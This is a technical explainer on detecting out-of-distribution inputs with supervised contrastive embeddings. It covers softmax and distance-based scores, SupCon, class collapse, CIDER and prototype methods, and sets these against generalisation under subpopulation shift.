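# Out-of-distribution detection with supervised contrastive embeddings, and how it differs from generalisation under subpopulation shift

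## Unfamiliar inputs and changed populations: the two problems

Out-of-distribution (OOD) detection is the task of deciding whether an input to a machine-learning model comes from the same source as the model's training data. *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a food classifier, which should reject a selfie rather than name a dish for it. Most methods give each input a familiarity score and reject inputs that score too low. Some compute the score from distances in the network's internal representation of inputs. These methods work best when training has placed inputs of the same class close together.

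Generalisation under subpopulation shift is a different problem, in which every input belongs to a class the model knows but the mix within the classes has changed. For example, a model for reading chest X-rays might move to a hospital with much older patients than those it was trained on. The hospital wants the model to read these patients' X-rays correctly, not refuse them, even for kinds of patient that were scarce in the training data.

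### What a classifier computes

A classifier takes an input, such as a photograph, and returns one label from a fixed list. Engineers build one by collecting labelled examples and adjusting the internal numbers of a neural network until its labels mostly match the given ones. They usually treat the examples as random draws from a probability distribution P(X, Y), called the training distribution, where X is the input and Y is its label. An input from this distribution is in-distribution (ID), and an input from a different distribution is out-of-distribution (OOD). This is an idealisation, because nobody can write down the distribution of all cat photographs, and engineers only have a sample from it.

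The network works in two stages. Its earlier layers turn the photograph into a vector, typically of a few hundred numbers or more, called the embedding. The last layer then computes one score for each known class from the embedding. These scores are the logits, written z₁ to z_K for K classes, and a formula called the softmax converts them into probabilities:

P(y = c | x) = exp(z_c) / (exp(z₁) + … + exp(z_K))

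The predicted label is the class with the highest probability. The denominator sums over only the known classes, so the probabilities add up to 1 for any input, leaving no probability for "none of these". With two classes, the result depends only on the gap between the two logits. Logits of 4 for cat and 1 for dog give 95% cat, and so do logits of −6 and −9, although such low scores might well indicate that the picture shows neither animal. The design relies on what Yang and colleagues call the closed-world assumption, that every later input will come from the training distribution.

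### An invented example

In this invented example, a team trains a classifier on 10,000 photographs, half of cats and half of dogs, nearly all taken indoors or on grass. Fifty of the dog photographs (1%) show otterhounds, a rare breed. Three situations arise after the classifier is released.

- (a) Someone uploads a picture of a fox. Neither label is right, so the system should refuse to answer.
- (b) Someone uploads a cat photographed in snow. The picture looks unlike the training pictures, but it shows a cat, and the system should answer "cat".
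- (c) The team deploys the system in a district where otterhounds make up 40% of the dogs. The system should answer "dog" for every one of them.

Case (c) can lower accuracy even when none of the pictures are unfamiliar. If the classifier gets 98% of ordinary dogs and 60% of otterhounds right, the same classifier's accuracy on dogs is 97.6% with the training mix and 82.8% in the new district.

The first two cases resemble examples in the literature. *Feed Two Birds with One Scone* (Bai, Canal and colleagues, 2023) describes a driving system trained in sunny weather, which should still recognise a car in snow and should reject a deer. *Handling Out-of-Distribution Data* (Tamang, Bouadjenek and colleagues, 2025) describes a cat-and-dog classifier that is shown a fox.

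Few would dispute the right response to the fox, but the cat in snow is more contentious. Bai and colleagues want the detector to accept such inputs. The "full-spectrum" benchmark used in *Ranked Activation Shift for Post-Hoc Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) likewise counts altered pictures of known classes as ID, to be labelled correctly. But *Dissecting Out-of-Distribution Detection and Open-Set Recognition* (2024) makes a case for flagging them, because a vision system used at night may perform worse even when it meets only familiar objects. Li, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-distribution detection in 3D applications*, go further and list a vehicle with a large bullbar among possible OOD inputs. Yang and colleagues offer a way to settle such cases with a broader definition, on which detection should catch the inputs to which a model cannot generalise, or to which its makers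 do not want it to. A hospital might reasonably want a diagnostic model to refuse any scan that departs from its training data, but for a pet classifier shown the cat in snow, "cat" seems plainly a better answer than a refusal.

### Three kinds of shift

The training distribution factors as P(X, Y) = P(X) · P(Y|X). P(X) describes how often each kind of input occurs, and P(Y|X) is the probability of each label given the input. P(Y) is the overall share of each class. Researchers describe shifts by which of these terms differ between training and deployment.

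**Covariate shift** is a change in P(X) while P(Y|X) stays the same. ("Covariate" is the statistical term for an input variable.) For example, snowy backgrounds might become more common, but a cat in snow is still labelled a cat.

**Semantic shift** is the appearance of classes absent from the training labels, as with the fox. Yang and colleagues express it as a change in P(Y) and note that P(X) also changes, because new classes bring new pictures.

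**Subpopulation shift** is a change in the proportions of subgroups. In *Change is Hard*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2023) write the training distribution as a mixture Σ α_g P_g, where P_g is the distribution within group g and α_g is the group's share. In deployment, each P_g stays the same but the shares change to β_g. In the example, cats make up 50% of both training and the new district, while otterhounds rise from 0.5% to 20% and other dogs fall from 49.5% to 30%.

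Subpopulation shift does not fit neatly into the terms used for the other two. In case (c), cats are still half of the pictures, so P(Y) has not changed, although P(X) has. If every photograph has an unambiguous label, P(Y|X) has not changed either, and the case is technically a covariate shift. But a blurred picture could show either an otterhound or a shaggy grey cat. Otterhounds are now forty times as common relative to cats, so the odds that this picture shows an otterhound rather than a cat are forty times what they were, and P(Y|X) has changed. If the share of dogs as a whole had also risen, P(Y) would have changed too.

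Authors also disagree about whether subpopulation shift includes groups absent from training. *WILDS* (Koh, Sagawa and colleagues, 2020), a benchmark of realistic distribution shifts, limits the term to cases where every group in the test data also occurs in training, and treats tests on wholly new groups as domain generalisation. The *Change is Hard* framework allows groups with no training data. A dog breed missing from the training set therefore falls under subpopulation shift in *Change is Hard* but not in *WILDS*. Koh and colleagues acknowledge that their distinction blurs when a group is very rare in training, which is roughly the case for the fifty otterhounds.

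The formulas for semantic shift vary even more. *From Local Geometry to Global Pseudo Labeling for Robust Positive Unlabeled Learning* (2026) and the survey by Yang, Zhou and colleagues define it as a change in P(Y). Taken literally, that definition includes a deployment where dogs outnumber cats nine to one but no new animal appears. *Beyond Binary Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) treats such reweighting separately, as label shift, because it does not change the range of possible inputs. Tamang and colleagues define semantic shift as a change in P(Y|X). *The Invisible Gorilla Effect in Out-of-distribution Detection* (2026) does the same and adds that P(X) stays about the same, which is hard to reconcile with a fox appearing where there were none before. *Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (2026), an introductory text, gives new classes as an example of covariate shift.

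These differences matter less in experiments than in theory. Whatever its formula, *The Invisible Gorilla Effect* counts an image as semantic OOD when its class is absent from training, and most benchmarks apply the same test. The list of training labels is a more reliable guide to what is semantically OOD than any of the formulas.

### The two tasks stated formally

A detector needs a score S(x) that is higher for more familiar inputs, and a threshold λ. Sun, Ming and colleagues (2022), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Nearest Neighbors*, give the usual rule:

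G(x) = ID if S(x) ≥ λ, and OOD if S(x) < λ

Methods differ mainly in the choice of the score S. Engineers typically set the threshold λ using ID data alone, so that the detector G accepts about 95% of it. They need no foxes for this, but G will reject about one cat or dog in twenty. G runs alongside the classifier, which labels whatever G accepts. To test G, researchers mix ID inputs with foreign ones and count how often it rejects an ID input or accepts a foreign one. They need to know where each input came from, but not its class.

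The other task has no refusals in it. Let f(x) be the label that the classifier returns, and let Q be a new distribution over inputs and the same known labels. The quantity of interest is

Acc_Q(f) = the probability that f(x) = y, for a pair (x, y) drawn from Q

If Q contains cats in snow, this measures OOD generalisation under covariate shift. If Q contains the same groups in new proportions, it measures generalisation under subpopulation shift. Nobody knows the future proportions, so researchers often report accuracy on the group where it is lowest. The formula doesn't apply to the fox, because its true label is not on the list and any answer would count as an error.

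### From softmax confidence to distance

*A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021) traces the term "out-of-distribution detection" to *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks* (Hendrycks and Gimpel, 2016). That paper scores each input by its highest softmax probability, S(x) = max_c P(y = c | x). The reasoning is that an input classified as "cat" with 99% probability is probably a cat, while one whose highest probability is only 55% may be something else.

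Softmax probabilities are misleading when taken at face value. Hendrycks and Gimpel trained a small network on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, and fed it random noise. The network classified the noise as digits with an average confidence of 91%. They attributed this to the exponential in the softmax, which turns small differences between logits into large differences between probabilities, so the probabilities are rarely spread evenly over the classes.

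Ranking inputs by confidence can still help separate familiar inputs from foreign ones. With the same noise, a randomly chosen digit received higher confidence than a randomly chosen noise image about 90% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. For a classifier of CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes, the figure was 95% against photographs of scenes. The results were weaker when the foreign inputs resembled the training data. The figure fell to 85% when the digit classifier was shown printed characters, and it was only 61% for a program that tags parts of speech in newspaper text when the foreign inputs were text from weblogs.

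Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018) proved in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* that ReLU networks, a very common type, are highly confident on almost every input that is scaled up far enough. The units of a ReLU network pass on positive numbers and replace negative ones with zero. Such a network divides the input space into finitely many regions, and within each region every logit is a linear function of the input plus a constant. If an input x is multiplied by a growing number α, the scaled input αx eventually stays inside a single region. The gaps between the logits then grow in proportion to α, and the softmax probability of the leading class approaches 1, so no rule based only on the output can catch such inputs. The result requires that no two classes have identical linear parts within a region, a condition that trained networks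 almost always meet.

Pixel values have an upper limit, so a photograph cannot be scaled indefinitely, and Hein and colleagues say that the theorem does not directly apply to images. A simpler explanation probably matters more for the fox. Training rewards the network for finding whatever features separate cats from dogs. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, point out that such a classifier may confidently label an aeroplane as a cat or dog if the picture happens to contain some of those features. A fox has a long muzzle, so if the network relies heavily on muzzle length, it will classify the fox as a dog, perhaps with high confidence.

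Lee, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks*, used the embedding instead of the output, scoring each input by how close its embedding lies to the nearest class average. Their distance measure accounts for the spread of the data. To see why this helps, imagine the embeddings as points on a plane, with cats clustered on the left, dogs on the right and the decision boundary between them. Confidence rises with distance from the boundary, so a fox whose embedding lies well to the right of the dogs would be classified as a dog with more confidence than most dogs are. It can still be detected as unfamiliar because it is far from the dog cluster.

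The test used a network trained on CIFAR-10, with photographs of house numbers as the unfamiliar inputs and a threshold that accepted 95% of in-distribution images. Softmax confidence rejected 32% of the house numbers, and the distance score rejected 55%. Slightly perturbing each input before scoring it and combining distances from several layers of the network raised the rejection rate to 96%. These two additions therefore accounted for about two thirds of the total improvement over softmax confidence.

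Every score of this kind relies on unfamiliar inputs being relatively far from the training data in the embedding. Ordinary classifier training does not guarantee this, because the standard loss, cross-entropy, rewards only a high probability for the correct label and does not penalise a network for placing a fox among the dogs. Sun and colleagues measured the distance to nearby training examples instead of to class averages, and found that this did not work well when applied directly to the embedding of a standard classifier. Results improved when they scaled all embeddings to the same length, and improved further with networks trained using the supervised contrastive loss (SupCon), which pulls embeddings of the same class together and pushes those of different classes apart.

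## How supervised contrastive training arranges the embedding

Khosla, Teterwak and colleagues (2020) introduced SupCon in *Supervised Contrastive Learning* as an alternative to cross-entropy for ordinary classification, and tested its accuracy and its robustness to blurred or noisy images. Researchers in out-of-distribution detection adopted it because it acts directly on the distances between embeddings.

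### From photograph to sphere

Training runs through the data in batches of N labelled photographs. For each batch:

1. The program makes two altered copies of every photograph, called views, by random cropping, recolouring and similar changes. A view keeps its photograph's label, so the batch now holds 2N labelled views.
2. The encoder, which is the network without its last layer, turns each view into an embedding. Khosla and colleagues used embeddings of 2,048 numbers, scaled to length 1.
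3. A small additional network, the projection head, turns each embedding into a shorter vector of 128 numbers, again scaled to length 1.
4. The program computes the SupCon loss from these projected vectors and adjusts the encoder and the projection head to reduce it.

Vectors of length 1 lie on the surface of a sphere, so they can differ only in direction. The dot product of two such vectors is the cosine of the angle between them. It is 1 if they point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles, and −1 if they point in opposite directions.

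After training, engineers discard the projection head. To get a classifier, they freeze the encoder and train a single linear layer on its embeddings with cross-entropy. Detectors usually use the embeddings too. For example, *SSD* (Sehwag, Chiang and Mittal, 2021) measures distances between embeddings, although the training loss was applied to the projection head's output. The embeddings may therefore keep information that the projection head discards.

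### The loss for one anchor

The loss takes each view in turn as the anchor, written i. The anchor's positives, P(i), are all the other views with the same label, including the other view of the same photograph. Its negatives are all the views with a different label. A(i) is the set of all views except the anchor. In a batch of 512 photographs from CIFAR-10, which has ten classes, an anchor has about 100 positives and 920 negatives.

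With zᵢ for the projected vector of view i, the formula of Khosla and colleagues is

L = Σᵢ (−1/|P(i)|) Σ_{p ∈ P(i)} log [ exp(zᵢ·z_p / τ) / Σ_{a ∈ A(i)} exp(zᵢ·z_a / τ) ]

The fraction is a softmax over the other views in the batch. It is close to 1 when the positive p is much closer to the anchor than any other view is. The temperature τ controls how strongly differences in cosine similarity affect the fraction.

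Take a dog as the anchor, in a tiny batch with one other view of a dog at cosine 0.9 and two cats at cosines 0.5 and 0.1. At temperature 0.1 the loss is

−log [ e⁹ / (e⁹ + e⁵ + e¹) ] ≈ 0.018

and at temperature 0.5 it is

−log [ e^1.8 / (e^1.8 + e^1.0 + e^0.2) ] ≈ 0.50

| View | Cosine with anchor | Softmax share, τ = 0.1 | Softmax share, τ = 0.5 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Other dog | 0.9 | 98.2% | 60.6% |
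| First cat | 0.5 | 1.8% | 27.2% |
| Second cat | 0.1 | 0.03% | 12.2% |

The angles are the same in both columns. At the lower temperature, training can barely reduce this anchor's loss any further, while at the higher one it can still reduce the loss by pushing both cats away. The gradient pushes the anchor away from each negative in proportion to that negative's share. At temperature 0.1, the push from the nearer cat is 55 times as strong as the push from the farther one, but at 0.5 it is only 2.2 times as strong. A low temperature therefore concentrates training on the negatives that the network is most likely to confuse with the anchor. Khosla and colleagues used 0.1, and found that lower temperatures helped until the arithmetic became unstable.

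### Inside or outside the logarithm

With several positives there is a choice to make. The formula above takes a logarithm for each positive and then averages. Khosla and colleagues also tried averaging the fractions first and taking one logarithm at the end:

Lᵢ = −log { (1/|P(i)|) Σ_{p ∈ P(i)} exp(zᵢ·z_p / τ) / Σ_{a ∈ A(i)} exp(zᵢ·z_a / τ) }

The two versions behave very differently despite looking similar. Suppose the batch also contains a second positive, a dog photographed from behind, whose cosine similarity to the anchor is 0.3. At temperature 0.1, the first version gives a loss of 3.02 and the second 0.71. With two positives, neither version can go below log 2, about 0.69, so the second is nearly at its minimum even though one of the dogs is farther from the anchor than a cat is. *Unbiased Supervised Contrastive Learning* (2022) explains that a single positive closer than all the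 negatives is enough to satisfy the second version. According to the gradient formulas, the first version pulls the anchor towards the distant dog about 11,000 times as hard as the second does in this example.

Khosla and colleagues found the same in practice. On ImageNet, a large collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, the first version reached 78.7% accuracy and the second 67.4%. They recommended the first, which is what "SupCon" normally means.

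The loss printed in *SSD* is the weaker version of the SupCon loss, with the average inside the logarithm. The experiments may have used a different version, because *How to exploit hyperspherical embeddings for out-of-distribution detection?* (Ming, Sun and colleagues, 2022) describes SSD+, the labelled variant of SSD, as using SupCon off the shelf. Anyone who rebuilds SSD+ from the printed formula would train with the loss that Khosla and colleagues rejected.

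### Cross-entropy and label-free training

Cross-entropy compares an image with the classes rather than with other images. The last layer has one weight vector per class, and the logit for a class is the dot product of the embedding and that class's vector, usually plus a constant. The loss is the negative log of the softmax probability for the correct label.

Cross-entropy does not fix the length of the vectors. If a dog photograph has logits of 4 for dog and 1 for cat, its loss is 0.049. Doubling the length of the embedding makes the logits 8 and 2 (ignoring the constants) and cuts the loss to 0.002, with every angle unchanged. Koromilas, Gianakopoulos and colleagues (2026), in *Neural Collapse by Design*, regard this freedom to vary length as the main difference between cross-entropy and SupCon. In their analysis, SupCon also compares images with classes, because pulling an anchor towards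 all its positives amounts to pulling it towards their mean. But SupCon fixes the lengths, so the network can reduce the loss only by changing the vectors' directions.

SupCon classifies only slightly more accurately than cross-entropy, so accuracy alone is unlikely to explain why detection researchers took up the loss. With the same ResNet-50 network, Khosla and colleagues report 96.0% for SupCon and 95.0% for cross-entropy on CIFAR-10, and 78.7% and 78.2% on ImageNet.

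SimCLR, a widely used training method that needs no labels, uses nearly the same loss formula as SupCon. The anchor's only positive is the second view of the same photograph, and all other views are negatives. The loss therefore pushes the embeddings of two different dogs apart as strongly as those of a dog and a cat with the same cosine similarity. Classifiers built on SimCLR embeddings are less accurate (93.6% on CIFAR-10 and 70.2% on ImageNet in the same comparison). But the network has to learn features that distinguish one dog from another, which neither cross-entropy nor SupCon rewards.

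### A dimension that the labels do not need

Those extra features can matter for detection. *Contrastive Training for Improved Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Winkens, Bunel and colleagues, 2020) illustrates this with a network whose input is two numbers, x₁ and x₂. The first number alone separates the two classes, so a network trained on the labels may ignore x₂ and still classify everything correctly. If it does, an input with an ordinary x₁ and an x₂ far outside its range in the training data gets the same embedding as a familiar input, and no distance score can tell the two apart.

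For the cat-and-dog classifier, x₁ might be muzzle shape and x₂ coat colour. A fox's red coat could show that it is neither a cat nor a dog, but only if the network retains some information about coat colour.

Yang, Kar and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Class Subspace*, trained ResNet-50 classifiers with cross-entropy on eight narrow datasets, including tissue slides and satellite pictures. The embeddings had 2,048 dimensions, but in six of the eight datasets nearly all the variation lay in about as many directions as there were classes. The exceptions were photographs of rocks and of household waste, where pictures within a class differ a great deal. Features that all the training pictures share, such as the look of a microscope slide, don't help separate the classes, so cross-entropy doesn't reward the network for representing them.

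Winkens and colleagues addressed this by training with SimCLR's loss for many epochs (passes through the data) and then with SimCLR's loss and cross-entropy together. In the toy case, SimCLR's loss requires the embedding to separate points with the same x₁, so x₂ becomes useful. This works only if x₂ varies within the training data. If every training photograph came from the same microscope, separating them would not require any feature of the microscope.

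Training without labels has the opposite weakness. Yang, Kar and colleagues also tested embeddings from DINOv2, a network trained without labels on highly varied images. With a threshold that accepted 95% of familiar inputs, the detector wrongly accepted 1% of pictures from other domains, but 81% of pictures from unseen classes in the same domain.

### Does SupCon avoid the problem?

Winkens and colleagues' argument for contrastive training does not support SupCon, even though SupCon is a contrastive loss. Their argument relies on contrast between images of the same class to preserve x₂, and SupCon treats those images as positives.

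In the toy case, if a network uses only x₁, each class sits at a single point and the two points are opposite each other on the sphere. An anchor with two positives then has cosine 1 with both, and its loss at temperature 0.1 is 0.69, the lowest possible value. If the network also represents x₂, and this moves one of the positives to cosine 0.8, the loss rises to 1.13. Representing x₂ therefore increases the SupCon loss, while bringing no benefit under cross-entropy.

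Graf, Hofer and colleagues (2021), in *Dissecting Supervised Contrastive Learning*, proved a general version of this. The SupCon loss is at its minimum exactly when two conditions hold:

- all members of a class have the same projected vector;
- the class vectors are spread evenly over the sphere, forming what geometers call a regular simplex.

The first condition is class collapse. The angle between classes in the second follows from a short calculation. In a regular simplex the K class vectors add up to zero, and every pair has the same cosine c. The squared length of their sum is K + K(K − 1)c, and setting this to zero gives

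c = −1 / (K − 1)

Two classes therefore end up 180° apart, three classes 120°, ten classes about 96° and a hundred classes just under 91°.

The proof assumes that the classes are equally large and that the encoder is powerful enough to map any image to any point in the embedding. It also assumes at least K − 1 dimensions, the minimum in which K vectors can all be equally far apart. The usual projection has 128 dimensions, which is enough for the 100 classes of CIFAR-100 but not for the 1,000 of ImageNet, so ImageNet's classes cannot all be equally far apart.

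Cross-entropy has the same minimum as SupCon if the length of the embeddings is limited. Researchers call this pattern neural collapse when it appears in networks trained with cross-entropy. Graf and colleagues found that networks trained with SupCon came closer to it, which makes the clusters tighter but is bad for x₂.

### How much detail survives

A class label such as "cat" covers many kinds of picture, which *The Details Matter* (2022) calls strata. Its examples are sleeping cats, jumping cats and cats swatting at a bug. The strata are unlabelled, and under full collapse all the strata in a class would share one point in the embedding.

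To test how much of this detail survives, the researchers trained networks on coarse labels, which for CIFAR-10 were "animal" and "vehicle". They then froze each network and fitted a linear layer to predict finer labels from its embeddings, such as the original ten classes of CIFAR-10. They compared SupCon with L_spread, a loss that adds a second term to a variant of SupCon. In that term, the anchor's positive is another view of the same image and the negatives are other members of its class, so the class cannot shrink to a point. The linear layer predicted the fine labels better with L_spread than with SupCon on all four datasets, by 23.6 percentage points on CIFAR-10 but only 0.2 points on the handwritten digits of MNIST.

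In the MNIST experiment, the coarse labels were "below 5" and "5 or above". The gain of 0.2 points removed 16.7% of the errors, so SupCon's own error rate must have been only about 1.2%. A linear layer could therefore identify the exact digit almost 99% of the time from the embeddings of a network trained only on whether a digit was below 5. Collapse was far from complete in this trained network, although the theorem applies to the minimum of the loss.

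One possible reason is that the theorem concerns the vectors to which the loss applies, and the embedding comes one step before them. Another is that real encoders cannot place images freely, and evidently have difficulty pulling together images that have little in common. When Graf and colleagues replaced some of the labels with random ones, SupCon needed disproportionately more training to fit them, and beyond a certain share of random labels it could no longer do so in the time allowed.

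In *Which Features are Learnt by Contrastive Learning?*, Xue, Joshi and colleagues (2023) add a third reason, that new images may not collapse even when the training images do. They studied a simplified model in which an animal is a cat or a dog and is either fluffy or not, with only the species as a label. They proved that the loss has many minima. At some of them a linear classifier can still predict fluffiness for new animals almost perfectly, but at the one with the smallest weights it can do no better than chance. In their simulation, training separated all four groups early on and later merged the fluffy and non-fluffy animals of each species, so how much detail survives may depend on how long training lasts. Their proofs are for a linear model and a close relative of the SupCon loss, and may not hold for a large image network. Adding the label-free loss prevented the collapse in their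 model. L_spread's extra term and Winkens and colleagues' combined training are meant to have a similar effect.

L_spread also affects common and rare strata differently. In a version of CIFAR-100 with some subclasses made artificially rare, the common subclasses formed tight clusters while members of the rare ones lay scattered through the embedding space. The fifty otterhounds among 5,000 dogs would probably be scattered too.

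On the evidence so far, SupCon is still open to the objection of Winkens and colleagues, though in practice it discards less information than the theory allows. Any advantage it has for detection probably comes from how it arranges the classes. Tight, well-separated clusters leave most of the sphere empty, and an unfamiliar input that lands there is easy to spot. *Controlling Neural Collapse Enhances Out-of-Distribution Detection and Transfer Learning* (2025) makes this point in favour of collapse, while Yang, Kar and colleagues call the fully collapsed geometry "catastrophic for OOD detection". The two claims concern different inputs. Class separation helps with an input whose features fall between those of the known classes, but it cannot help with one that differs only in features the network no longer represents.

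### CIDER: a loss designed for detection

Ming and colleagues set out to improve the arrangement of the classes directly. Their method, CIDER, gives each class c a prototype μ_c, a vector of length 1 that stands for the class. It models the projected vectors of the class with a von Mises-Fisher distribution, which is roughly a bell curve on a sphere:

p(z; μ_c, κ) = Z(κ) · exp(κ μ_c·z)

The density is highest in the direction of the prototype and decreases as the angle from it grows. A large κ means a tight cluster, and κ = 0 means the points are spread uniformly over the sphere. Z(κ) is a constant that makes the density integrate to 1.

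If all classes have the same κ, the probability that a vector z belongs to class c is a softmax over its cosines with the prototypes, with temperature τ = 1/κ. Maximising the probability of the correct class for all N training images gives the compactness loss, where μ_{y(i)} is the prototype of image i's own class:

L_comp = −(1/N) Σᵢ log [ exp(zᵢ·μ_{y(i)} / τ) / Σ_c exp(zᵢ·μ_c / τ) ]

This is cross-entropy with all vectors held at length 1 and the prototypes in place of the weight vectors. A second term, the dispersion loss, involves only the K prototypes:

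L_dis = (1/K) Σ_c log [ (1/(K − 1)) Σ_{j ≠ c} exp(μ_c·μ_j / τ) ]

The dispersion loss falls as the prototypes move apart. Because of the exponential, the closest pair affects it most. For example, if the cat and dog prototypes have a cosine similarity of 0.5 and the lorry prototype has a similarity of −0.5 to each, the loss at temperature 0.1 is about 1.2. It would be −5 if all three pairs were at −0.5. Nearly all of the difference comes from the cat and dog prototypes.

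CIDER minimises L_dis + λ L_comp, with λ = 2 by default. Computing exact class means after every step would be slow, so the program nudges the prototype each time it processes an image of the class, and rescales the result to length 1:

μ_c ← normalise(α μ_c + (1 − α) z)

With α close to 1 the prototype moves slowly and averages over many images.

Ming and colleagues argue that dispersion helps because unfamiliar inputs lie between the known clusters, as a fox would lie between cat and dog. If the cat and dog prototypes are 60° apart, a fox halfway between them is 30° from each. If the prototypes are 96° apart, as in an even spread of ten classes, the fox is 48° from each and much easier to distinguish from an ordinary cat. For a network trained on CIFAR-10 with SupCon, they measured an average angle of just under 30° between familiar and unfamiliar inputs. They consider this too small and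 report that CIDER improved the separation by 42%.

Graf and colleagues proved that the classes are as far apart as possible at the minimum of the SupCon loss. Training never quite reaches that minimum, but adding a separate term that spreads out the class prototypes can bring the embedding closer to it. CIDER's contribution is therefore probably a better way to reach much the same arrangement.

The argument also assumes that the fox lands in the middle, but neither term of the loss ensures this, because no fox appears in training. If the network relies mainly on the muzzle, the fox will land among the dogs, however far away the cats are.

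### Fixing the prototypes in advance

The best arrangement of the class prototypes is known beforehand, so it need not be learned during training. *Provable Discriminative Hyperspherical Embedding for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Zou, Wan and colleagues, 2025) computes rough class means and adjusts them before the main training begins, until every pair has a cosine of −1/(K − 1). The loss for this step penalises the squared difference between each pair's cosine and that target. The adjusted means then serve as fixed prototypes, and the main training only has to bring the image embeddings close to them, which takes about half of CIDER's computing time.

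According to a theorem offered in support of the design, the share of unfamiliar inputs that a distance-based detector wrongly accepts is proportional to the average distance within classes divided by the average distance between them. This ratio does not include the unfamiliar inputs, so their effect must enter through the constant of proportionality or the theorem's assumptions. A lower ratio therefore does not guarantee that the detector will reject any particular kind of unfamiliar input.

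An even spread also ignores what the classes mean, so cat is as far from dog as it is from lorry. *Balanced Hyperbolic Embeddings Are Natural Out-of-Distribution Detectors* (Kasarla, van Spengler and Mettes, 2025) instead places the prototypes according to a tree of the classes, so that cat and dog, which share the parent "animal", stay fairly close. It uses hyperbolic space, represented as the inside of a ball where distances grow towards the edge. Two points on the same radius, 0.1 apart in ordinary terms, have a hyperbolic distance of 0.20 if one is at the centre, and of 1.15 if they lie at 0.85 and 0.95 of the way to the edge. This leaves plenty of room near the edge for the tree's many branches.

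Kasarla and colleagues' procedure first adjusts the positions of the class prototypes until distances in the ball match distances in the tree. A second term keeps classes at the same level of the tree equally far from the centre, because small branches otherwise drift inwards. Specific classes end up near the edge and general categories nearer the centre. The prototypes then stay fixed while the encoder learns to place each image close to its class. They expect unfamiliar inputs to fall between clusters if they are related to known classes, and near the centre if they are not.

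Both groups report better detection than CIDER, although one group's method moves similar classes as far apart as possible and the other's keeps them together. Maximal dispersion is therefore unlikely to be the only arrangement that works.

### Several prototypes per class

With one prototype per class, a sleeping cat and a jumping cat have to move to the same place. Lu, Gong and colleagues (2024), in *Learning with Mixture of Prototypes for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, argue that this is unrealistic for varied classes. Forcing such images together produces loose clusters, and loose clusters overlap with unfamiliar inputs. Their method, PALM, gives each class several prototypes and describes the class as a mixture of von Mises-Fisher distributions. Each training image gets a set of weights that tie it mainly to the nearest prototypes of its own class, and the probability of a class becomes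 a weighted sum over its prototypes:

P(c | z) = Σ_k w_{c,k} exp(μ_{c,k}·z / τ) / Σ_j Σ_k w_{j,k} exp(μ_{j,k}·z / τ)

A second loss applies only to the prototypes. It pulls prototypes of the same class together and pushes prototypes of different classes apart. This keeps each class in one region of the sphere without collapsing it to a point.

PALM may still fail to represent rare subgroups separately. It spreads the images in a class evenly over that class's prototypes, so with six prototypes, each represents about a sixth of the dogs. There are so few otterhounds that they would probably share a prototype with other breeds.

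The number of prototypes is also the same for every class and has to be chosen by hand. Peng, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Learning with Adaptive Prototype Manifolds for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, trained PALM with six prototypes for each of the hundred classes of CIFAR-100. They found 55 pairs of prototypes from different classes, such as leopard and tiger, that had almost merged. Their method chooses the number for each class before training. It groups the class's images into different numbers of clusters and picks the number that describes them best, with a penalty for each additional cluster. The grouping uses features from DINOv2, a network trained on far more images than the classifier is, which gives the method some advantage in comparisons with methods that use only the training set.

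*How to Achieve Prototypical Birth and Death for OOD Detection?* (Peng, Yu and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that instead changes the number of prototypes during training. When the images around a prototype are much more spread out than is usual for their class, the method splits the prototype in two along the direction in which the images vary most. It removes a prototype that is close to another class relative to its distance from the nearest prototype of its own class. Removal is meant to keep the boundaries between classes clear, but it could delete prototypes that represent unusual members of a class. If the otterhounds did get their own prototype, and it lay near the shaggy grey cats and far from the other dogs, this rule would remove it.

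## Turning distances into a decision

Once training has arranged the embeddings, the network stays fixed, and building a detector takes four steps:

1. Run every training photograph through the network and store the embeddings, or a summary of them such as the class means.
2. Compute a familiarity score for each of a separate set of ID photographs that played no part in training.
3. Set the threshold λ so that 95% of these held-out photographs score at least λ.
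4. Embed each new input, compute its score, and reject it if the score is below λ.

With 1,000 held-out photographs of cats and dogs, λ would be the 51st lowest score. Sehwag and colleagues also reserve part of their ID data to set the threshold. Using the training photographs would make the threshold too strict, because training has pulled their embeddings together, and the embeddings of new photographs usually lie a little further out.

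### Distance to the class means

Lee and colleagues score an input by its Mahalanobis distance to the nearest class mean:

S(x) = −min_c (h − μ_c)ᵀ C⁻¹ (h − μ_c)

Here h is the embedding of x, μ_c is the mean embedding of class c, and C is the covariance matrix, which describes how far and in which directions embeddings typically vary around their class mean. Because of the minus sign, a higher score means a more familiar input.

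The effect of C⁻¹ is easiest to see along the eigenvectors of C. These are perpendicular directions v_j along which the variations are uncorrelated, and the eigenvalue σ_j² is the variance along v_j. The distance is then a sum over directions:

(h − μ_c)ᵀ C⁻¹ (h − μ_c) = Σ_j [v_j · (h − μ_c)]² / σ_j²

Suppose the variance is 9 along one direction and 1 along another. An embedding 3 units from the mean along the first direction has a distance of 9/9 = 1, while one 3 units away along the second has a distance of 9/1 = 9. The Euclidean distance is 3 in both cases.

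Sehwag and colleagues found that the directions with the highest variance dominate Euclidean distance but are the least useful for telling ID from OOD images. This makes sense, because if ID images already vary widely along a direction, an OOD image has to lie very far out along it to stand out.

The formula is statistically justified if each class forms a Gaussian cloud (a multidimensional bell curve) and all the clouds share the covariance C. The score then ranks inputs by their probability density under the nearest class. Lee and colleagues note that such clouds would produce exactly the softmax probabilities of a standard classifier, and infer that a trained classifier's embeddings might be Gaussian. But other shapes can also produce a softmax, so the embeddings need not be Gaussian.

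Sharing one covariance matrix among the classes also helps when each class has few images. *Probabilistic Modeling of Deep Features for Out-of-Distribution and Adversarial Detection* (2019) points out that a class's own covariance matrix has no inverse if the class has fewer images than the embedding has dimensions. ImageNet has roughly a thousand images per class, too few for 2,048-dimensional embeddings, but more than a million in total.

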